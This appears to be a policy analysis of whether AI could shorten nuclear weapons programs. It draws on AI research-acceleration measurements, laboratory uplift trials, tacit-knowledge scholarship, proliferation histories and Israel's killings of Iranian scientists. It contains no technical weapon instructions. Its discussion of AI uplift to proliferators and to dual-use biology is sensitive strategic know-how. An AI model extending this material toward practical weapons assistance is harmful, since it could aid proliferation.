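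Outside help is probably the closest historical parallel to AI, and its effects varied a great deal. Stolen American secrets helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner than forecast, and analysts left most of that help out of their estimates because they didn't know about it. Yusuf considers foreign assistance a major factor in proliferation, citing Chinese help to Pakistan and French help to Israel. Montgomery found that clandestine help was often of poor quality and even counterproductive, and that Libya and Iraq failed despite receiving a lot of it. Both can be right if help mainly benefits programs that are already competent. If so, forecasters should adjust more for AI when a state has experienced engineers and working institutions, and they could infer little from a government's access to a capable model alone.

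The agencies became good at judging intentions only by learning from repeated errors. There is no public case in which a weapons program used AI heavily and analysts could later check their estimate of its timeline. Forecasters are therefore in a position similar to that of analysts in 1957 and 1958, when fewer than half of the events they called certain happened.

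## Which steps of a weapons program AI could shorten

The argument that AI will shorten nuclear timelines has four premises:

1. Much of the work in a weapons program is calculation, engineering and planning.
2. AI speeds up that kind of work.
3. The work lies on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the shortest possible length of a project.
4. The state can get suitable AI and knows how to use it.

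If all four premises hold, the program finishes sooner. Each holds to some degree, so most of the disagreement is about how much time AI would save, and one weak premise can reduce the time saved to almost nothing.

### How much of the work is calculation, engineering and planning

A weapons program involves a lot of desk work, such as designing plants and components, modeling how they will behave, ordering equipment, scheduling teams and analyzing test results. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) see possible uses for AI at every stage from research to delivery. They think it is strongest at modeling, simulation and comparing large numbers of designs. But they write that the main obstacle is still getting fissile material, which AI cannot produce.

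They also ask what problem AI would solve for a state that wants a bomb. Scientists solved many of the technical problems decades ago, and the first nuclear states managed without modern computers. The experts they interviewed think many states would rather use proven methods than risk new ones. This is a good reason to doubt that AI-invented designs would matter much for a first weapon, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI would save time. Engineers still have to work through a proven method themselves, and AI could help them do it faster.

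Desk work may be a growing share of a weapons program. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. They argue that technological innovation increasingly consists of software rather than manufactured objects, and they list increased proliferation among the resulting risks. But they describe nuclear weapons themselves as fairly insulated from technological change. Any figure for the share of desk work is a guess, since states don't publish the work schedules of their weapons programs.

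### How much AI has sped up civilian research

Some of the most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from AI companies, which have begun to measure its effect on their own researchers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks in the fall of 2026 studying Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. By that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

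The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

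Individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra treats these two as equally important and so squares the required speed-up in algorithms, which gives a labor speed-up of four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labor speed-up needed today is larger, perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

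Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and the staff's figure is only their impression. But if both figures are roughly right, people in a field where nearly all the work is done on computers can work ten times faster and only double the rate of progress, because they still have to wait for experiments. A weapons program has to wait for construction, deliveries and enrichment, which take much longer.

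OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the same question inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

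A completion rate allows only a rough estimate of the speed-up. If people did the remaining 54% of the shorter tasks themselves, and checking the agents' work took no time, those tasks would need 54% of the human labor they used to, a speed-up of about 1.9. The time spent checking lowers this figure, but agents raise it by working in parallel and helping with tasks they can't finish alone. OpenAI has reported that its agents do 3.1 days of work for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

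### Whether the gains carry over to physical work

These figures come from companies that work almost entirely in software. Some evidence about work with materials and instruments comes from biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each AI agent received the records that existed when the scientists had to choose their next experiment, and had to make the choice itself. The researchers graded it on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided.

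The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. The sample of 20 tasks is small, and the test may be a little harsh because a laboratory's own decision isn't always the only good one. Still, the result suggests AI would help most where an experienced person can supply such hints.

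OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says everyday laboratory work is difficult because it involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of five minutes per LabBench task, but a wrong answer can waste far more time than the AI saves if it leads a laboratory to run a useless month-long experiment.

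Biology is an imperfect stand-in for nuclear engineering. Metals and machines behave more predictably than living cells, so agents might do better with them. But biologists publish large amounts of data, while much of the data on nuclear weapons is classified. Bajema and Zarka consider the lack of good data one of the main limits on AI's usefulness to a weapons program. They also expect AI to take on more hands-on work if it becomes well integrated with robots.

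### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

If AI speeds up only some of the work, the new length of the program is:

T' = T × [(1 − f) + f/s]

T is the length of the timeline without AI, and T' is its length with AI. f is the share of critical-path time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a computer program runs with extra processors.

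Suppose AI makes some of the work in a hypothetical 12-month program five times as fast. If that work takes up a quarter of the critical path, it shrinks from 3 months to 0.6 and the program takes 9.6 months. If it takes up 60%, it shrinks from 7.2 months to about 1.4 and the program takes about 6.2 months. The table adds other speed-ups and a ten-year program. None of the numbers describes a real country.

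| Invented program | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 | Instant AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, f = 0.25 | 10.5 months | 9.6 months | 9.3 months | 9.0 months |
| 12 months, f = 0.6 | 8.4 months | 6.2 months | 5.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 10 years, f = 0.3 | 8.5 years | 7.6 years | 7.3 years | 7.0 years |

Once AI is several times faster than people, further increases in speed save little time. In the first program, going from five times faster to ten times faster saves about nine days, while raising the share of work that AI can speed up from 25% to 60% saves more than three months. An analyst following a weapons program should therefore pay more attention to whether AI has become useful for new kinds of work than to how fast the latest model is.

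The results at Anthropic offer a rough check on these examples. With f = 0.6 and s = 5, the weapons program runs 1.9 times as fast as without AI, slightly more than the 1.8 that METR's figures imply for a software company. A program that has to handle uranium and build plants seems unlikely to gain that much from today's AI. With f = 0.25, the program runs 1.25 times as fast, which seems more plausible.

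### Why states far from the threshold may gain more

With a speed-up of five, the ten-year program in the table finishes 2.4 years early, while the 12-month program with f = 0.25 finishes 2.4 months early. AI saves a similar share of both programs (24% and 20%), so it saves far more time in the longer one. A threshold state has already built most of its plants, trained its engineers and learned from its mistakes, so AI can no longer shorten that work.

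Bajema and Zarka suggest that AI might help countries newly seeking nuclear weapons more than established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. They also conclude that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", because those with expertise and resources can make the best use of it. Both could be true if a newcomer has more work for AI to shorten but fewer people who can use AI well. On that reasoning, AI would save the most time for an industrial country with many good engineers but little experience of weapons work. Some of the US allies now reconsidering their non-nuclear status may fit that description better than Iran.

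### Steps that run in parallel

The formula treats f as fixed, but AI can change which steps are on the critical path. Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a device and nine months to produce the fissile material, and does both at once. Leaving aside final assembly, it has a weapon after 12 months. If AI halves the device work to six months, the state still needs nine months because producing the material is now the longer task, and speeding up the device work further would not shorten the total.

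The United States had to wait for enriched uranium to complete its 1945 uranium bomb, and South Africa had to wait for it to complete its first device. Faster work on the rest of the device would not have given either country that weapon sooner, though faster engineering of the enrichment plants might have.

Before the strikes of June 2025, AI help with the device could have shortened Iran's total time, because building the device would have taken longer than enriching the uranium. If the uranium would now take longer, AI would save time mainly by helping Iran plan the recovery of its enriched uranium and repair its enrichment capacity, but much of that work is physical.

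### Failed attempts, management and procurement

AI could also reduce the number of times a state has to repeat a step. Suppose a manufacturing step takes a month per attempt and succeeds one time in four, so it takes four months on average. If better analysis of the failures raised the success rate to one in two, the average would fall to two months, even though each attempt would still take a month. An analyst who had counted the step as physical work that AI can't speed up would leave this saving out of the formula.

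Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that engineers can increasingly simulate what once required great effort or full-scale tests. Bajema and Zarka are more cautious because a design that works in a simulation may fail in a real experiment. Publicly available AI models can also cause failures, since they sometimes give plausible but wrong answers that an inexperienced user may not notice until a part fails.

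Better management could shorten a program without speeding up any single task. An AI system could track thousands of connected tasks and warn when a late component is about to delay several teams. The gain might be large if Jacques Hymans is right that many weapons programs failed mainly because of poor management. But some management problems are political, and a planning system would produce a false schedule if it relied on unrealistic promises like those Iraqi scientists made to Saddam Hussein.

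Procurement can also hold up a program for months, especially under sanctions. Bajema and Zarka think AI could help states find materials and manage supply chains. That might shorten the search for a supplier, but the supplier still has to make and ship the goods, and governments can refuse an export license or stop a shipment.

A single value of s also hides large differences between tasks, like those OpenAI found among its own. If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast and the other half 1.5 times as fast, the simple average of the two speedups is 5.75, but the whole job goes only 2.6 times as fast because the slower half takes up most of the remaining time.

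### Whether the state can use the AI

Because open-weight models are available, getting a capable model is probably not the main obstacle, even under sanctions. Adapting it to weapons work is harder. According to Bajema and Zarka, a custom system needs computing power, specialists and carefully prepared data, much of which is secret or doesn't exist. AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same teams, and bureaucracies are slow to bring them together. Many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't put the answers into practice.

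Alexander Montgomery, a skeptic about clandestine foreign help, also has doubts about AI. Allison and Herzog report his 2025 argument that states may struggle to adopt emerging technologies and integrate them into nuclear programs. In the past, complex equipment, weak institutions and the need for tacit knowledge (skill gained through practice) slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

Allison and Herzog reply that those cases involved specialized hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose product that businesses everywhere already use. A state is therefore likely to have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations. Developers also have commercial reasons to make their models good at all kinds of mathematics, programming and science, so a weapons program can benefit from abilities developed for other purposes.

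The reply is convincing about how quickly people can learn to use AI. An engineer who already uses an AI agent for civilian work needs little training to use it on a weapons project. The reply is less convincing about organizations, which were a large part of Montgomery's concern. A secret program divides its staff into groups that know little about each other's work, and an AI system is less useful if it has access to only one group's files. Another weakness is the comparison with Ukraine, where soldiers could try out cheap drones in combat every day and quickly drop whatever failed. A nuclear program gets few chances to test anything, and its mistakes have serious consequences. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that the models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than that of human researchers.

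Adopting AI also takes time, which matters most for a state close to a weapon. Suppose a threshold state has four months of work left and AI can make 40% of it three times as fast. That would save just over a month. If the engineers spend the first month setting up the system and learning when to trust it, they gain almost nothing. A government that had already spent years using AI in its civilian nuclear industry would keep most of the saving.

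## Practical knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't fully put into words or diagrams. A 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), gives the example of riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride couldn't write instructions that would let a beginner do it. Explicit knowledge is information in words or symbols, which people can copy and send anywhere. AI models learn mostly from explicit knowledge, so if a weapons program depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a model would save less time than its knowledge of physics would suggest.

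People use the term "practical knowledge" for at least three things. Manual skill is what a good machinist or welder has. Judgment is knowing which small irregularities will ruin the result. Coordination belongs to an organization rather than to any one person, so a state can't hire it from abroad as it might hire a skilled machinist. A laboratory with thousands of staff works only if its groups know whom to ask and can tell the director bad news.

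### Evidence from the weapons laboratories

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American nuclear weapons laboratories, without asking for secrets. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out important physics, so they also relied on judgment. A prediction of a bomb's yield counted as "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the test result. Recruits with relevant degrees learned mostly by working alongside senior colleagues, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of the craft but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

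Judgment mattered in the factories too. Production plants sent one laboratory 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

The early history also suggests that physics was the easier part. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy once the fissile material was available. The first staffing plan, in 1942, provided for about 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

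Countries that tried to copy the American bomb had to redo much of this work. Even with Klaus Fuchs's detailed description of the bomb, Soviet scientists took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader asked for 70 people and officials questioned the number, but the project eventually needed many times that. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, who wrote a manual from memory when they came home, but it still took five years to build its own bomb. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and needed several more years to master it.

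These histories are weaker evidence than they look. Nearly all these countries also had to produce their fissile material, so the total times don't show how long the design work took, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. American designers had an interest in stressing judgment, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and could argue that judgment decays without testing. They also worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error, whereas a simple first device is more forgiving. And as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every country that had followed the United States succeeded with its first test, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the skill can be learned only from people who already have it. (North Korea's failure in 2006 came later.)

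MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from their evidence that nuclear weapons could in part be "uninvented". If nobody designed or built one for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might disappear, and a government that wanted weapons again would have to reinvent them even if it had the old documents. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in an account of how disarmament could be made hard to reverse. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the loss would be incomplete, because everyone would still know that a bomb is possible and civilian nuclear plants would keep some of the relevant skills alive. This limit matters a great deal for threshold states, which usually have such plants and the people who run them.

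### Why later programs took longer

Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) covers 17 countries that decided to pursue a bomb, excluding those that only explored the option. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began from 1970 onward, three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years on average. The economist Thomas Schelling had predicted the opposite trend in 1976. He expected that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs.

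| Country | Start | Outcome by 2012 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Succeeded | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Succeeded | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Succeeded | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Unresolved | 26 and counting |
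| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

Hymans measures the time from the decision to pursue a bomb to the first successful test, or to the first usable weapons if the state skipped testing. Hymans admits that the dates are uncertain, but other lists of nuclear programs show the same trend.

The fall in the success rate is hard to attribute to chance. Excluding Iran, six of 16 projects failed, all in the later group. If failures were distributed at random, that would happen only about 1% of the time. The longer average time is much weaker evidence because it is based on three countries, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. South Africa was as quick as the early programs. Iran's entry is also doubtful because its coordinated weapons effort apparently stopped in 2003, and a voluntary pause isn't evidence of how hard the work is.

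Hymans's explanation is political. Scientists and engineers work well when their rulers respect their professional standards, and rulers in states with weak institutions tend not to. They interfere in technical decisions, reward loyalty and set impossible deadlines, and staff learn to avoid attention. *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* (Foreign Policy In Focus) lists the results as "bureaucratic sloth, corruption, and endless blame shifting", with Iraq as the example. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, Hibbs (2013) also treats management as likely to determine whether a program gets the bomb.

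There are rival explanations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the year that divides the earlier programs from the later ones, and later programs had to hide from inspectors and buy equipment in secret. Several of the failures also had causes outside the laboratory. Israel bombed Syria's reactor, the Gulf War ended Iraq's program, and American pressure helped end South Korea's. Hymans considers the treaty, alliances, military threats and money, and judges them useful but insufficient explanations. The evidence supports him in one respect, because the later projects were no faster even though most of those countries had run a research reactor for years before they sought a bomb, while the first three nuclear powers had started in an almost unknown field.

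Management probably explains part of the slowdown, but 17 cases are too few to separate its effect from those of secrecy and outside pressure. Hymans argues that foreign attacks have tended to unite politicians and scientists behind a bomb. If he is right and management does matter, the strikes on Iran may partly fix the kind of management problems that slowed other programs.

### Libya and Fogbank

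Libya looks like the clearest case of a state that bought equipment and documents and still failed. A. Q. Khan's network sold it weapon design papers as well as the equipment that inspectors later found still in its packing. Libya told the IAEA in 2004 that it had had nobody competent to evaluate the papers. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis (2013) writes that Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for making weapons, but that it was unclear who there could have used it. Even with the whole system, Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skills to run it.

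But Libya is an imperfect test. The most important deliveries came only in the program's last few years, and Muammar Gaddafi gave the program up in return for better relations with the West before Libyan engineers had spent long trying to use what they had bought. The program had also achieved very little for most of its 33 years, which suggests that weak institutions and a shortage of trained people held it back more than the lack of any particular piece of practical knowledge. The case shows that purchases can't create a program where there was hardly one before, but it is weaker evidence about a country like Iran, which has trained engineers and decades of practice.

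The United States has lost practical knowledge that it once had. Around 2000 it decided to refurbish an old warhead and needed a material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of how the material was made, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Recovering the process cost about $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

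Documents alone would not have solved the problem. According to *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, an account published by Los Alamos, the first new batches came out wrong even when staff followed the historical process. Staff eventually found that one modern ingredient differed slightly from the old one, and that the difference affected the result. The original workers hadn't known this, so they could not have told their successors. Some of what looks like lost skill may therefore have been luck that nobody noticed at the time.

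The United States still remade Fogbank, though late, because it had money, laboratories and experts in related fields. Dennis takes the same view of tacit knowledge in general, calling its absence a "show slower", not a "show stopper". A program without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer.

### Small teams that mastered centrifuges

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, makes the strongest case that practical knowledge is no longer much of a barrier. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that even developing countries may already have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons. He bases this on the history of gas centrifuges in twenty countries. Fourteen of them acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and Kemp thinks many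 or most developing countries could now assemble those resources. MIT News' *Rethinking nuclear security efforts* adds that existing controls on technology would not have stopped those programs.

Kemp argues that countries' abilities have grown while the technology has not changed. The basic centrifuge design dates from the 1960s, and skills that were rare then are now common in ordinary industry. Kemp concludes that governments should put more effort into reducing the demand for nuclear weapons and rely less on keeping equipment out of reach.

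Kemp and Hymans can both be right, because Kemp asks whether a country could master the centrifuge and Hymans asks whether it ended up with a bomb. Brazil, for example, learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges, but Hymans's table lists it as an abandoned weapons project. Hymans also accepts that building a bomb may have become easier in purely technical terms. If both are right, a small team can acquire the manual skill and judgment for centrifuges fairly quickly, but the state may fail to organize the many such teams that a weapons program needs.

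Centrifuges may also be an unusually favorable case. Engineers can build one, run it until it breaks, and try again, learning quickly and at modest cost. Weapon designers get far fewer chances. Kemp's history is therefore good evidence that small groups can re-create tacit knowledge when they can practice, but weaker evidence about the steps they can't practice.

### Manual skill and the laboratory trials

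Allison and Herzog expect AI to automate the transfer of tacit knowledge by guiding less experienced people through practical steps. In their worst case, the best systems would rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. Bajema and Zarka start from the stricter premise that AI can directly help only with things people have already turned into data, or with manual processes that machines can take over. Tacit knowledge is by definition not fully written down, so under this premise AI has to recover it from sources such as photographs, sensor readings or the results of failed attempts.

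No published trial has tested this in nuclear engineering. The nearest evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the participants attempted physical tasks that together resemble a virology workflow.

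AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) completed the core workflow, against five (6.6%) in the internet group, and these numbers are far too small to settle whether AI helped. The separate tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five. On growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a modest harm) to 2.62.

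AI appears to help much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on written and computational problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The two trials used different people and problems, so the comparison is rough, but a factor of four in this trial and 1.4 in the other is what one would expect if manual skill were hard to get from AI.

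If the factor of 1.4 applied to each attempt at a manufacturing step that workers repeat until it succeeds, the average number of attempts would fall by 29%, and seven months of trial and error would shrink to five. Applying the factor this way is a stretch, because the trial measured how many people succeeded, not how often each attempt did.

The analogy with a state program is weak and could overstate or understate how much AI would help. The participants were beginners who had a few weeks, while a threshold state has experienced technicians who can practice for years. They need less help, but they can ask better questions and recognize a bad answer. Metalwork also differs from growing cells, and a mistake with uranium is more serious than a ruined cell culture. The models in the first trial are about a year and a half old. Today's models are much better at technical reasoning and interpreting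 images, so the trial probably understates what AI could now do for a beginner.

Machines can also take over skilled work. Dennis describes how a now-routine method for copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, until manufacturers built that skill into equipment anyone could buy. AI could speed up this process by controlling machine tools or spotting defects as they appear. But in the 1980s Iraq had ample computing power, relevant software and a great deal of imported equipment, and inspectors still identified a lack of skilled personnel as its main weakness, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi.

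### Judgment and coordination

AI could probably add most to judgment, at least in ordinary engineering. The technical literature used to train a model describes far more ways for a casting or a pump to fail than any one engineer has seen. But a program needs to know which failure it is facing. In the LabBench results, agents usually missed the right next experiment but improved with a hint, which suggests that AI was still weak at this kind of diagnosis in 2026. Judgment about weapons is harder still. American designers developed theirs by comparing predictions with nuclear tests, but the results of those tests are secret, and a threshold state has none of its own.

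The United States stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958, leaving weapon designers with calculations but no tests. Staff who remembered that period told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust their computer programs too much, especially younger staff after some senior colleagues had left. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how aging affected some weapons. A state that relied on AI for a first device would also be tempted to trust its calculations too much, and it would have less experience to guard against this.

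AI can help least with coordination problems if Hymans is right about their causes. Planning software can't stop a ruler from overruling engineers or punishing those who report delays. AI might help indirectly by reducing the number of people a program needs. Calculations that once occupied rooms full of staff at Los Alamos now run on an ordinary computer. A smaller team has less to coordinate, but it also has fewer people who might notice an error, and losing any one of them would set it back more.

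## Killing nuclear scientists, and whether AI could replace them

If a weapons program depends on skills that only a few people have, killing those people should slow it down. Israel has acted on that reasoning openly since June 2025, and probably did so in secret for years before. The killings would delay a program less if AI could supply part of what the dead scientists knew.

### The record

Governments have considered killing nuclear scientists since the Second World War, when an American intelligence agency sent Moe Berg, a baseball player turned spy, to a lecture by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg was to shoot Heisenberg if the talk suggested that Germany was close to a bomb, but he decided not to, as Nuclear Secrecy Blog recounts. The political scientists Whitlark and Jordan have collected nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a government captured,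 threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. In a talk at the Notre Dame International Security Center, Whitlark put the number of killings at 48.

| Date | Who died | Israel's public position |
|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian engineer working for Iraq's nuclear program, in Paris | Never claimed it |
| January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi | Did not claim it |
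| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Did not claim it |
| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Did not claim it |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Did not claim it |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, former head of the Amad Plan | Did not claim it |
| June 2025 | At least 14 scientists | Claimed them |
| February and March 2026 | The head and former head of Fakhrizadeh's organization, its research chief, and others | Claimed several |

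The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six Iranian scientists killed before June 2025, one more than the table lists. The sixth is probably Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who died in 2007 in disputed circumstances. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived an attack in November 2010, became head of Iran's atomic energy organization a few months later, and died in the June 2025 strikes.

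The figure of 14 comes from Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, in an Associated Press interview published by Arab News as *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The Israeli military said nine of them died in the opening wave, and it has published eleven names. The institute's figure of 19 is too high as a count of weapons scientists, because it includes eight more people, listed in Iranian media, whom the institute could not link to weapons work. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. Another was an AI specialist who died when a building across the street exploded, and who may not have been a target.

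The 2026 war widened the campaign. On its first day, the Israeli military announced that it had killed the chairman of SPND (the Persian acronym for the defense research organization that Fakhrizadeh founded), Hossein Jabal Amelian, and a former chairman (IDF, 2026). In March, Netanyahu claimed that Israel had killed a senior nuclear scientist and then two more, according to Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026). Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026) reported that an airstrike on March 28 killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and members of his family, and that his wife had died in an attack on him the previous June.

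Not all the scientists killed were senior. *Before winding down the war*, an April 2026 CNN report by Salem and Shalev, describes the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a young nuclear scientist with little public record beyond a few research papers and his time as a doctoral student.

### Whether the killings are lawful

International humanitarian law forbids deliberately killing civilians. Legal scholars told the Associated Press that a nuclear scientist might lose that protection by belonging to the armed forces or taking a direct part in hostilities. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the Iranian scientists were legitimate targets because Iran's government calls for Israel's elimination and they were helping it get the means to do that. He adds that German and Japanese leaders would gladly have killed the scientists of the Manhattan Project. That is probably true,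 but it is weak evidence of what the law allows. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law at Emory, thinks outsiders can't reach a conclusion without knowing what each scientist did and what Israel knew.

The governments dispute those facts. Zarka said the scientists died because they were personally involved in making a weapon, "not because of the fact that they knew physics". US intelligence agencies disagreed. The IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

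Even if Israel is right about the program, "direct participation" fits the scientists poorly, because lawyers usually apply the term to particular acts of fighting, not to research on a weapon that doesn't exist yet. The argument from membership in the armed forces is stronger for some of the dead. All eleven on the Israeli list had worked at or with SPND, which answers to Iran's defense ministry, and a few had served in the Revolutionary Guards. But a ministry's civilian employees are still civilians. Whoever carried out the killings of 2010 to 2020 has a weaker case than Israel had in 2025, because there was no open war in those years for the law of war to govern.

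The law also requires an attacker to weigh the harm to bystanders. The missiles that killed Mohammad Reza Sadighi hours before the 2025 ceasefire also killed 15 other people, some of them relatives, according to Ynet's *Iran's atomic bomb hope*. His 17-year-old son had died in an earlier attempt to kill him. Airwars, which documents civilian casualties, records an apparent Israeli drone strike on June 20, 2025, that killed a reported nuclear scientist and his wife at home and injured their daughter. It lists the couple as civilians.

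Milani and Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, call threats against Iranian scientists "morally indefensible" whatever their source, including the prison terms that Iran's own government has imposed. A defender of the killings can answer that a nuclear attack would kill vastly more people. That argument depends on how much the killings reduce the chance of a bomb, and it sets no obvious limit on who may be killed. Pavel Podvig, an analyst in Geneva, asked in 2025 whether Israel would go on to kill students who study physics. Less than a year later, an Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets included libraries, laboratories, the people working in them, "and also the ranks that could replace them".

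### How much time the killings bought

Zarka claimed that the loss of "the whole group" had thrown the program back "by quite a number of years". David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". According to the institute, nine of the eleven men on the Israeli list were veterans of the Amad Plan, and at least six had been senior managers at SPND. The institute argues that in such a secretive program, probably only a few people knew the latest work and how its parts were meant to fit together.

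The second purpose is to frighten off successors. During the 2025 war, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of Iranians that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. Recruits now have to fear airstrikes and colleagues who might inform on them.

The American estimates don't support a delay of years. After the strikes of June 2025, US intelligence added about six months, nine at most, to its estimate of the time needed to build a bomb. That increase covers the combined effect of the wrecked enrichment plants, the buried uranium and the scientists' deaths. The estimate didn't change in the spring of 2026, after Israel had killed more scientists. Zarka may have meant a missile warhead, for which a longer delay is more plausible. Slattery and colleagues also cite the killings as one reason the setback could be larger than estimated.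 Still, the claim of "quite a number of years" comes from the government that carried out the killings, and nobody has published evidence for it.

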